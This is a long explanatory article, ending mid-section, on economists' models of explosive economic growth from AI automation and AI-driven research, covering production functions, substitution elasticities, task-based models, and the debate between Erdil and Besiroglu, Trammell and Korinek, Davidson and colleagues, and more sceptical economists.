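# Economists who model explosive growth from AI, and their dispute with the rest of the profession

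## What explosive growth would be, and the economics needed to follow the dispute

Explosive growth, in the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), is growth of output at least several times faster than today's. Rich economies now grow by roughly 2 percent a year. A minority of academic economists have built models in which AI able to do most human work raises growth to 15 percent or more, and in some of these models growth has no upper limit. Most of the profession expects far less. In the survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the median economist, the median AI company employee and the median member of the public all expected the United States economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. By contrast, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI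 company Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15 percent a year. The paper attaches no probability to that scenario, and its mildest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

Authors use different thresholds for "explosive" growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, require world output to exceed its highest level in any earlier year by 30 percent, so a mere rebound after a collapse does not count. The economist William Nordhaus uses 20 percent in tests for an approaching singularity. Authors also differ in whether they measure world output, United States output or output per person. The choice matters little at growth rates this high, because population in the rich countries grows by less than 1 percent a year.

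### The record and the arithmetic

Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Income dipped below this trend in the Great Depression and rebounded with the wartime recovery. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period, but none of them visibly changed the growth rate. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, discusses the same possibility.

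Growth was close to zero before the Industrial Revolution and then rose. For this reason, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe constant growth as a recent anomaly and see no reason to rule out another acceleration.

Growth rates compound, and people have poor intuition for compounding. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise readers to estimate a level first (how much richer will people be in 15 years?) and then work out the growth rate it implies. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

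| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 8 times | 66 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

The slower an economy grows at first, the faster it must grow later to double by a given date. If it grows by 2 percent a year for the first five years, it must grow by about 6 percent a year for the next ten to reach twice its original size by year 15.

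### Three meanings of "faster growth"

People who say that AI will speed up growth may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

One is a rise in the level of output. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which made productivity grow faster while households and firms were adopting it. Once everyone had one, growth returned to its earlier rate, but output per hour stayed permanently higher. A technology that makes the economy 20 percent larger over ten years adds about 1.8 percentage points to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards. A large enough rise in level can still count as explosive growth if it happens quickly enough. Output that doubles in three years grows by 26 percent a year, even if growth then falls back to 2 percent.

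Another form of explosive growth is a higher steady rate. The Industrial Revolution raised growth in this way, from almost nothing to a little over 2 percent. An economy whose growth rate rose from 2 percent to 20 percent and stayed there would be growing explosively.

Economists in this debate use "economic singularity" to mean a growth rate that itself keeps rising. Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter on which much of the later work builds. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a particular date, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

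A short calculation shows how the Type II case arises. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in the longer first version of *Economic growth under transformative AI*, take a technology whose growth rate is proportional to its own level. Suppose it doubles in the first year. Its growth rate has then doubled too, so the next doubling takes half a year, the one after that a quarter, and so on. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical economy could complete that path. The modellers have in mind an economy that follows it for a while, until land, energy or something else limits growth.

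A growth rate can rise without being high. If an economy's annual growth rate rose steadily from 2 percent to 3 percent over a century, the economy would be accelerating the whole time, but its growth would not be explosive.

### Production, income shares and substitution

To say where faster growth might come from, economists start with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The simplest has two inputs: labour (L), the work people do, and capital (K), the machines, buildings and software they do it with. A common form is the Cobb-Douglas function,

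Y = A · K^a · L^(1−a),

where Y is output and a is a number between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles output. Doubling capital alone, with a at one third, raises output by only 26 percent, and the next doubling, which takes twice as many new machines, yields another 26 percent. These are diminishing returns to capital. The two inputs also differ in how they grow. An economy can turn part of its output into more machines, while the number of workers depends on births, migration and schooling.

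Under competition, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners of machines and other assets. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the capital share equals a. Across developed countries it has historically stayed near one third. The shares and the growth rate have both been roughly constant, and these patterns are known as the Kaldor facts, after the economist Nicholas Kaldor. Growth theorists have long built their models to reproduce these facts.

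The remaining letter, A, stands for total factor productivity (TFP), which covers everything that raises output without more labour or capital. Statisticians compute it as a remainder. If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, and capital earns a third of income, the inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of growth and TFP for the other 1.3.

Much of the dispute depends on another number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Left shoes and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes when they get cheaper. Food and other goods have a higher elasticity, but it is still below 1, and food's share of people's incomes fell as it became plentiful. Economists call pairs with σ below 1 gross complements. Factory-made and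 handmade goods are gross substitutes, with σ above 1. Trammell and Korinek note that as factories produced more cheap goods, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

What σ does to growth is easiest to see with numbers. The standard formula for a constant elasticity, with the two inputs weighted equally, is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If K, L and Y all start at 1 and capital is multiplied by 100 while labour stays fixed, the effect on output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. With σ at 0.5, output rises to 1.98, the capital share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, and no further amount of capital can lift output above 2. With σ at 2, output rises to 30, the capital share rises to 91 percent, and more capital keeps raising output without limit. The Cobb-Douglas function is the borderline case, with σ at 1. Trammell and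 Korinek put σ at no more than 1 in today's economy.

### Tasks and weak links

A single elasticity for the whole economy is crude, because a machine may replace a worker entirely at one job and be useless at the next. Most recent work therefore uses a task-based model, in which output requires many tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and either labour or capital can do each one. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper, and automation is the switch from people to machines. Substitution between tasks is harder. Korinek and colleagues set σ between tasks at 0.5, following earlier estimates for broad groups of occupations, though they acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

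With σ below 1, some tasks become weak links, which limit total output because no other task can stand in for them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the extreme case of an economy with an infinite amount of every task but one, where output would equal the amount of that one task. The usual engineering example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because cold had made a rubber seal brittle, no matter how well everything else on board worked.

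Task-based models thus contain two elasticities, and an estimate of one should not be treated as an estimate of the other. The first is how easily tasks replace each other, and the second is how easily capital replaces labour in the economy as a whole. The second is higher when firms can respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks.

### Where new ideas come from

The production functions above don't explain why TFP rises. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, attributes the rise to research. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a machine, so a larger stock of ideas raises everyone's output. But ideas also get harder to find. In a simple version of the theory, the growth rate of A is proportional to R/A^β, where R is research effort and β measures how quickly progress gets harder as a field advances. Growth can then hold steady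 only if research effort keeps growing, and the long-run growth rate of A is the growth rate of R divided by β. The best-known estimate for the whole US economy, from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2020, corresponds to a β of about 3.1, so research effort that grows by 4 percent a year sustains TFP growth of about 1.3 percent. A single doubling of research effort speeds up growth for a time and eventually raises the level of A to about 25 percent above what it would have been, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate.

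The theory also casts doubt on the 2 percent line. According to Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, rising education, better use of talent and a growing share of people in research have held US growth well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. None of these gains can continue forever, and population growth is slowing, so growth without AI might well drift below 2 percent.

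### The four positions

The economists in this dispute all use these tools, and some have written papers together. Anton Korinek has written with Jones and also with Tom Davidson, whose models point to much faster change. The economists have taken four positions.

Trammell and Korinek, and Erdil and Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, argue that machines able to replace workers throughout production could bring explosive growth even without faster research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study explosive growth that would come from research itself, with AI helping to find ideas that improve AI and other technology. Jones and Tonetti expect automation to accelerate growth, but slowly, over decades, because weak links remain. Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to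 15 years and double-digit growth extremely unlikely. Daron Acemoglu is at the low end of those who expect single-digit growth, and has estimated that AI will add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to TFP growth over a decade.

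## The argument from machines that replace workers in production

Saving can give an economy more machines, but not more workers. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) describes how the bottleneck has changed over time. Before the Industrial Revolution it was land, while labour was reproducible because population grew with the food supply. In the industrial age labour became the bottleneck and capital the reproducible input. If AI and robots can do the work of people, labour becomes reproducible as well as capital. This is why Trammell and Korinek, like Erdil and Besiroglu, think that automating production could multiply the growth rate even without faster research.

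### Growth in proportion to capital

Each year an economy adds to its capital what it saves and loses what wears out. As a share of the existing capital, this comes to

growth of capital = s · (Y/K) − δ,

where s is the share of output that people save and invest, Y/K is yearly output per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out in a year. Take saving of 25 percent, capital worth three times yearly output, and depreciation of 5 percent. Capital then grows by 0.25 × ⅓ − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year.

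Capital can't keep growing at that rate if the number of workers and the technology stay fixed. With a capital share of one third, diminishing returns cut output per unit of capital from 0.33 to 0.21 by the time capital has doubled. At the same saving rate, capital then grows by about 0.25 percent a year, because nearly all investment replaces worn-out machines.

If capital can instead do everything labour does, doubling the machines doubles output, since nothing else is in short supply. The exponent on capital becomes 1, and the Cobb-Douglas function simplifies to Y = A·K, which economists call an AK model. Output per unit of capital stays at A however much capital the economy accumulates. The economy grows at sA − δ every year, where s is the saving rate and δ is the depreciation rate, with no extra workers and no new technology. Even Moll and Imas, who expect single-digit growth, concede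 that a textbook model can produce explosive growth.

Proportional growth need not be explosive, though. With the numbers above, the economy would grow by 3.3 percent a year forever. To grow by 30 percent a year with the same saving and depreciation, it would need an A of 1.4. Capital would then have to produce about 1.4 times its own value in output each year, more than four times as much as in the example.

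| Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth with 25% saving | Growth with 50% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.3% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 35% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 65% |

Saving more raises growth, but only to a limit. An economy that produced 0.33 units of output per unit of capital would grow by only 28 percent even if it saved all its output.

### The price of an AI worker

Much of today's capital consists of buildings, roads and machines that are of little use without people. A computer that did a whole job by itself could be far more productive. If it cost $15,000 and did $60,000 worth of work a year, its annual output would be worth four times its cost.

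Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate such a price. They assume that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second and that AI software is as efficient as the brain, and find that 2023 hardware would supply that much computation for about $15,000 per worker. In their model, people invest in both AI workers and ordinary capital, and technology does not improve. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At $15,000, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

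The required saving rate depends heavily on the inputs. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, a high-end estimate, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save their entire income. The $15,000 figure also assumes that chips last three years, but the formula ignores depreciation. If about 30 percent of the machines wear out each year, the required saving rate doubles to 40 percent, a level some East Asian countries have reached.

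The biggest omission is the cost of robots. Industrial robots for jobs such as spot welding cost around $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, the formula would require a saving rate of about 83 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that robots may become much cheaper as factories make more of them. They also note that the price of computation was halving roughly every 2.5 years, a pace that would cut it more than 200-fold in two decades. Their calculation leaves out a rush of demand for chips, which would push the price up. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the United States labour force.

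### The labour share and wages

Trammell and Korinek published the latest version of their review in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. They call AI transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. An elasticity of substitution above 1 between capital and labour is enough for this.

In the simplest case, machines substitute perfectly for workers and output is AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labor, B is what a worker produces, and A can stand for the number of machines that a machine builds in a year. If A is fixed, output grows exponentially, and quickly unless A or the saving rate is very low. If A rises by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate keeps rising too, which is a Type I explosion. Trammell and Korinek expect A to rise because, once workers no longer limit production, inventors gain more from improving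 machines than from making workers more productive.

The review examines the investor's choice between consuming now and later, and finds that saving cannot fall fast enough as people grow richer to stop the acceleration, because the return on capital keeps rising. The exception is a population that becomes ever less willing to postpone consumption as its income rises.

The labour share, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero as machines multiply. But if machines can make more machines without workers, while consumer goods require both labour and capital with an elasticity of substitution between them of exactly 1, consumption grows quickly and labour keeps a constant share of the income from making those goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends so heavily on that exact value.

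Workers can still earn good wages as their share of output shrinks toward zero, if output grows fast enough. The review reaches no firm conclusion on whether they would. It compares humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have exactly the same skills as the natives, wages return to their original level once the economy has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain from trading with them, and wages rise with output.

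Wages can also fall. Suppose robots work alone in one sector, while people work with equipment in another. When robots improve, investors move capital out of the human sector and into robots, so each worker has less equipment. If equipment earns a third of income in the human sector, wages rise only if technology there improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

The review also contains an argument that does not depend on a breakthrough in AI. Suppose a machine able to do any job is possible but far too expensive today. As the economy grows, wages rise while the machine's price stays the same, so firms eventually find it worth buying. Trammell and Korinek infer that fast growth with a plummeting labour share will probably arrive at some point, but the argument does not show when.

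### Hanson, Korinek and Suh, and GATE

In a 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson built an early quantitative model in which computers can either assist workers or replace them. The exponents in the production function are 0.25 on labour, 0.5 on ordinary capital and 0.02 on computers, and the price of computers halves every two years. While computers are too expensive to replace people, output grows by 4.3 percent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they are cheap enough to take over human jobs, output grows by 45 percent a year and doubles every 18 months. If people still insist on human service in some jobs, so that the exponent on human labour falls to 0.05 instead of zero, output still doubles every 27 months.

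Hanson assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, so the jump does not require output to be exactly proportional to capital, but it does depend on computers continuing to get cheaper. If computer prices stay constant, the same formula gives growth of only about 4.3 percent after machines have replaced workers. Wages fall as fast as computer prices unless people especially value services from other people, but anyone who owns a fixed share of the capital grows rich. Hanson also cited a very uncertain extrapolation of economic history in which the world economy would begin to double every one or two years around 2025, which has not happened.

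Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs for each, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises steadily. They also assume that tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In their business-as-usual scenario, machines automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows by about 2 percent a year. Machines can perform every task after 20 years in one AGI scenario and after 5 years in another, and in both, growth settles at 18 percent a year.

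That 18 percent follows from the AK formula. Korinek and Suh set output per unit of capital at 0.5 and depreciation at 10 percent, and households that look ahead choose to save 56 percent of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18. If the same households saved 25 percent, growth would be 2.5 percent. The result therefore depends on people responding to high returns by saving at more than twice the rate in the earlier example. Capital would earn a return of 40 percent a year after depreciation, because when it does all the work it receives all the income.

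Wages collapse in both AGI scenarios before automation is complete. To see why, suppose machines can do 90 percent of tasks, and count one unit of capital as the amount that does the work of one person. If the economy has more than nine units of capital per worker, machines do all of the 90 percent, people do the rest, and labour is scarce and well paid. With fewer than nine, there are more people than the last 10 percent of tasks require. Some of them do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone earns what a machine earns. This holds however strongly the tasks complement each other. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital is built relative to how fast tasks are automated. In a fourth scenario, where AI takes over many tasks quickly but a long tail of tasks remains, wages collapse and start growing again around year 9, once capital has caught up.

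Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), adds an account of how AI is built. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which determine what tasks AI can do and how many digital workers it supplies. The extra output then pays for more investment. Labour gradually becomes something the economy can accumulate, and growth approaches the AK pattern. The model holds technology outside AI fixed. It also makes rapid expansion expensive, because the cost of new capital rises with the square of the amount added. Users can include an input in fixed supply, such as land.

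With its default settings, the GATE model gives growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls far too aggressive to be plausible. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* describes another odd result, in which the model immediately puts 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into developing AI. Both results stem partly from the model's assumptions that software alone can replace people at every task, without robots, and that a single planner who knows how automation will unfold makes all the investment decisions. Epoch AI has added optional settings for investors who are unsure how far automation will go, for developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and for displaced workers who can't easily change tasks. The model is most useful for seeing how much each assumption matters, and its default run isn't evidence of when explosive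 growth will start.

### Runaway growth when tasks are complements

In the models discussed so far, a task that machines never master can hold back everything else. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe how such bottlenecks can gradually disappear because labour "trains its own replacement". Each time someone performs a task, the work generates data that make machines better at it. When tasks are complements, the economy has to keep producing the ones that machines do badly, so people go on doing them and generating data until the machines catch up.

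If the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly, following a power law, so people continue to do some work for a long time. Wages rise at first and then stagnate. If people can also save and build more capital, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose machines do everything, nothing wears out, and output per unit of capital is D^η, where D is all the data produced so far and η is any positive number, however small. Each unit of output adds one unit to D and s units to capital, so capital ends up close to s·D. Output is then about s·D^(1+η). The stock of data therefore grows more than proportionally to its size, which is the condition for a Type II explosion. Farboodi and colleagues show that the result holds even with steeply diminishing returns to data and fast depreciation of machines, because data don't wear out.

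Nordhaus's supply-side model requires capital and labour to be gross substitutes in the economy as a whole. Here they only have to be perfect substitutes within each task. That is still a demanding assumption, since it means machines could eventually learn every task. Data must also keep improving machines without limit. If machine productivity had a ceiling, growth would settle at a constant rate, as in the AK model. Even if all these conditions hold, the finite date that the model predicts could be far off.

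### Land, energy and materials

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of Erdil and Besiroglu, objects that proportional growth requires the exponent on capital to be exactly 1. If it is even slightly lower, diminishing returns set in and growth from saving alone eventually fades. Land and raw materials are an obvious reason to expect an exponent below 1, since nobody can manufacture more land.

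The point is correct, but growth can take a long time to fade. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, according to Trammell and Korinek, which suggests an exponent on capital of about 0.95 once machines do all the work. With that exponent, in the economy whose capital initially grows by 30 percent a year, capital still grows by 26 percent a year after it has multiplied tenfold, and by 20 percent after a thousandfold increase. With an exponent of one third, the first tenfold increase would cut growth to 2.5 percent. Technological progress also raises growth more when capital can do all the work. In the long run, TFP growth of 1 percent a year supports output growth of 1.5 percent if the exponent is one third, and 20 percent if it is 0.95.

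This reply depends on resources keeping their small share of income. If land or energy is a gross complement to everything else, its share rises as machines multiply, and it eventually becomes the limit on output. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge that energy is hard to replace over short periods, and that its share has probably stayed low only because people kept inventing ways to use less of it. They still expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period before resources limit it. Korinek and Suh examine a harsher case, with no technological progress and a fixed input that earns 10 percent of income. In that case growth stops, and wages collapse even though some tasks are never automated.

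Physical limits leave considerable room for growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so the energy needed to mine and refine them limits their supply. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that urban and built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million habitable square kilometres. If output needed built-up land in fixed proportion, it could grow about 67-fold before the land ran out. At 30 percent a year, that growth would take 16 years, and a 5,000-fold increase in energy use would take a little over 32.

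So these limits rule out permanent explosive growth but allow a few decades of it. A separate difficulty, which seems more serious, is how fast anyone could build the power stations, mines and factories. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent. They think doubling the higher figure is feasible when AI helps with the building. But China was copying plants and methods that already existed elsewhere, and it had a large supply of workers to move into the plants.

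### How likely Erdil and Besiroglu think it is

Full automation may never arrive, so Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate what partial automation would do. Suppose that machines supply 90 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts and all workers move into the remaining 10 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output rises 100-fold and then stops rising. If a quarter of tasks stay human and the elasticity is one third, output rises 8-fold. Whether either rise counts as explosive depends on its speed. An 8-fold rise averages 30 percent a year only if it takes less than eight years. The calculation also assumes unlimited machine output in the automated tasks. If machines never supplied more than about ten times today's input to any task, output could rise at most about tenfold, even with full automation.

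They then go through nine objections, including that governments might restrict AI. They expect some countries to ignore such restrictions because they would gain so much by doing so. They cite the Industrial Revolution, when England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad until the country repealed the bans.

Demand is another worry. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that people remain the final consumers, and that even the rich have only 24 hours a day to consume. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude, even without new products. They grant that growth would be harder to sustain if AI made more of everything without inventing anything new.

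They judge five of the objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth and the other four very unlikely to. Even so, the chance that at least one does could be high. If each of the five had an independent 20 percent chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that none would block it would be only 33 percent. They reply that the obstacles are not independent, because very capable AI would help overcome most of them at once, while weak AI would fail to overcome several.

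Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI able to do most or all human work arrives in that time. They consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. A 2021 report by Tom Davidson put the chance at 30 percent on a similar condition. Both figures are judgements, since no formula turns the nine verdicts into a probability, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn that they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have been able to test them.

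## The argument from AI that does research

Besides supplying workers that can be copied, AI could raise growth by doing research, including research that improves AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". That conclusion doesn't follow if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, Davidson and colleagues calculate how much automation it would take to overcome this difficulty.

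### Why self-improvement can fade out

Let S be the quality of software and suppose that it improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β),

where β measures how quickly progress gets harder. If S starts at 1 and β is 1, software improves by the same amount every year. The first doubling takes one year, the second two years and the third four. If β is 0, every doubling takes equally long. Growth explodes only if β is negative. With β at −1, the doublings take half a year, a quarter and an eighth, and S becomes infinite after one year. Aghion, Jones and Jones used an equation of this type to re-examine Good's claim. Davidson and colleagues use positive values of β for every field in their model, so by this equation alone progress would slow down.

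But the equation assumes a fixed research effort. Suppose instead that AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so research effort grows in proportion to S. The equation becomes

dS/dt = S · S^(1−β) = S^(2−β),

and growth now explodes if β is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is an earlier treatment of this case. They expect such an explosion to be especially fast, because software can improve without anyone having to build a factory.

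### Two feedback loops

Besides software research, Davidson and colleagues model research on computer hardware, research on all other technology, and the production of goods and services. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how much computation a dollar of chips provides, and how many dollars' worth of chips the economy has.

This creates a technological feedback loop between research fields. Better software supplies more AI labour, some of which designs better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers in both fields. There is also an economic loop. AI labour raises output, and people spend part of the extra output on chips, which supply more AI labour. Growth explodes if

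fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1.

Each f is the share of tasks that AI performs in production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or other research (A). Each research field has its own β. The capital share is α, so 1 − α is the labour share.

To see where the terms come from, suppose the economy gets 1 percent more AI labour.

- **Software research, fS/βS.** Research effort rises by fS percent, which eventually makes software fS/βS percent better. The same chips can then run that much more AI labour.
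- **Hardware research, fH/βH.** The same reasoning applies, except that the gain comes from more computation per dollar.
- **Production, fY.** With a labour share of 0.6, output at first rises by only 0.6 × fY percent. The economy invests part of this and builds up capital until output has risen by fY percent. Spending on chips rises in the same proportion.
- **Other research, fA/((1 − α)βA).** Technology improves by fA/βA percent. Once capital has caught up, each percent of improvement raises output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 percent, and this also pays for chips.

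The sum is the extra AI labour, in percent, that the original 1 percent produces. If it is below 1, each round of feedback is weaker than the last and the process dies down, but if it is above 1, each round is stronger.

### How much automation it takes

Davidson and colleagues set β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for other technology, and they set the labour share at about 0.6.

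| Where AI does the work | β | Eventual effect of doubling research effort | Added to the sum by every 10 percent of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 2 times better | 0.10 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 32 times better | 0.50 |
| Other research | 3.1 | 1.25 times better | 0.05 |
| Production | none | none | 0.10 |

If AI performs the same share of tasks in production and in all three kinds of research, about 13 percent is enough for explosive growth. At 13.3 percent, the four terms are 0.133 for production, 0.133 for software, 0.665 for hardware and 0.072 for other research, which add up to just over 1. If AI works only in software and hardware research, it must do 17 percent of the tasks in each, and if it works only in hardware research, it must do 20 percent.

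Fully automating software research alone gives exactly 1, the threshold. Fully automating production alone also gives exactly 1, which is the AK case, where the growth rate is constant. Fully automating other research alone would give only 0.54.

Automation below the threshold still speeds up growth. In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect rises steeply with automation because each round of feedback adds to the one before, which multiplies any initial push by 1/(1 − the combined strength of the loops). They amplify a push 1.4 times with 4 percent automation everywhere, 2.5 times with 8 percent, and more than 10 times with 12 percent.

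The column also puts the impact of automating hardware research at about ten times that of automating final production. The values above give a ratio of five.

The 13 percent result depends mostly on hardware. Hardware's low β reflects sixty years of rapid improvement in chips, the trend known as Moore's law. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold for equal automation would rise to 20 percent. If it were 1, the same as software's, the threshold would rise to 28 percent. Changing software's β affects the threshold much less.

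These thresholds may look close to what AI already does. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Korinek and Davidson, cite figures from Anthropic. The share of its research and development (R&D) work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. A company's count of its own tasks is only a loose guide to f, which must also capture how much each task matters for progress. If AI did 26 percent of all software research, that would contribute 0.26 to the sum, and AI would also have to do about 15 percent of hardware research to reach the threshold.

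### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. They calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress, and simulated output becomes infinite within six years.

The sum in this case is about 1.33. Software contributes 1, and the 5 percent elsewhere contributes 0.33, of which hardware research accounts for 0.25. Without the automated hardware research, the sum would exceed the threshold by only 0.08.

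The margin matters because an economy just over the threshold can take a very long time to explode. Suppose a quantity starts out growing by 20 percent a year, and its growth rate rises by 0.05 percent each time its level rises by 1 percent. It becomes infinite after 100 years, or after 10 years if the growth rate rises by 0.5 percent each time. Davidson and colleagues also warn that output may take many decades to become infinite when the feedback is close to the threshold.

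They call the six-year result an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration. It assumes that the tasks people still do never become a bottleneck, and it depends on a hardware loop that is slow in practice. Chan and colleagues note that better AI software can be used in research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. The condition determines whether growth eventually explodes, but it doesn't include construction times, so it can't by itself show when.

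### Complementary tasks and the speed of automation

The 13 percent result depends on combining tasks in a Cobb-Douglas function, where more AI labour always helps, even if AI can do only a few tasks. If AI did 13 percent of research tasks, a millionfold increase in AI labour would raise research effort about sixfold.

The result is very different if tasks are complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, unlimited AI labour in 13 percent of them could raise research effort to at most 1.32 times what the human researchers achieve alone. As AI labour becomes abundant, each additional unit adds less, and the feedback weakens. Jones and Tonetti expect this mechanism to keep the acceleration slow.

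Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth can still occur if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Under the constant-elasticity formula, AI labour keeps its weight in research only if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by (1 − σ) percent for each 1 percent increase in AI labour per researcher, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the human share must halve every time AI labour quadruples, and it must fall by 68 percent in a year when AI labour grows tenfold. If automation keeps this pace, the original condition still applies, with AI's weight in each sector replacing its share of tasks.

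In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates whether AI research is meeting such a requirement. Standard models measure research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the work AI gets from a given amount of computing power. Both must improve fast enough, because efficiency gains alone leave the remaining human tasks as a bottleneck, while capability gains alone spread the same computing power over more tasks without adding any AI labour.

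To measure capability, Tadepalli uses time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The calculation combines three estimates:

1. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. About 46 percent of that growth came from better software, and the rest from more computing power.
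3. Long tasks make up a predictable share of the work, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of what people still have to do.

Together with a σ of 0.61, these imply that capability improves 3.45 times as fast as an explosion requires. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so even this condition could fail. The calculation also assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. Some short tasks, such as judging whether a result is interesting, may take longer to automate than some long ones. METR's tasks also come mainly from software, so they offer little evidence on how fast AI could automate work in chip factories or biology laboratories.

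### How hard is it to improve software?

Software research alone is at the threshold for an explosion, so a modest error in its β could change the conclusion about whether it produces one. Economists usually report 1/β, which they call the returns to research effort, or r. Software alone can produce an explosion if r is above 1.

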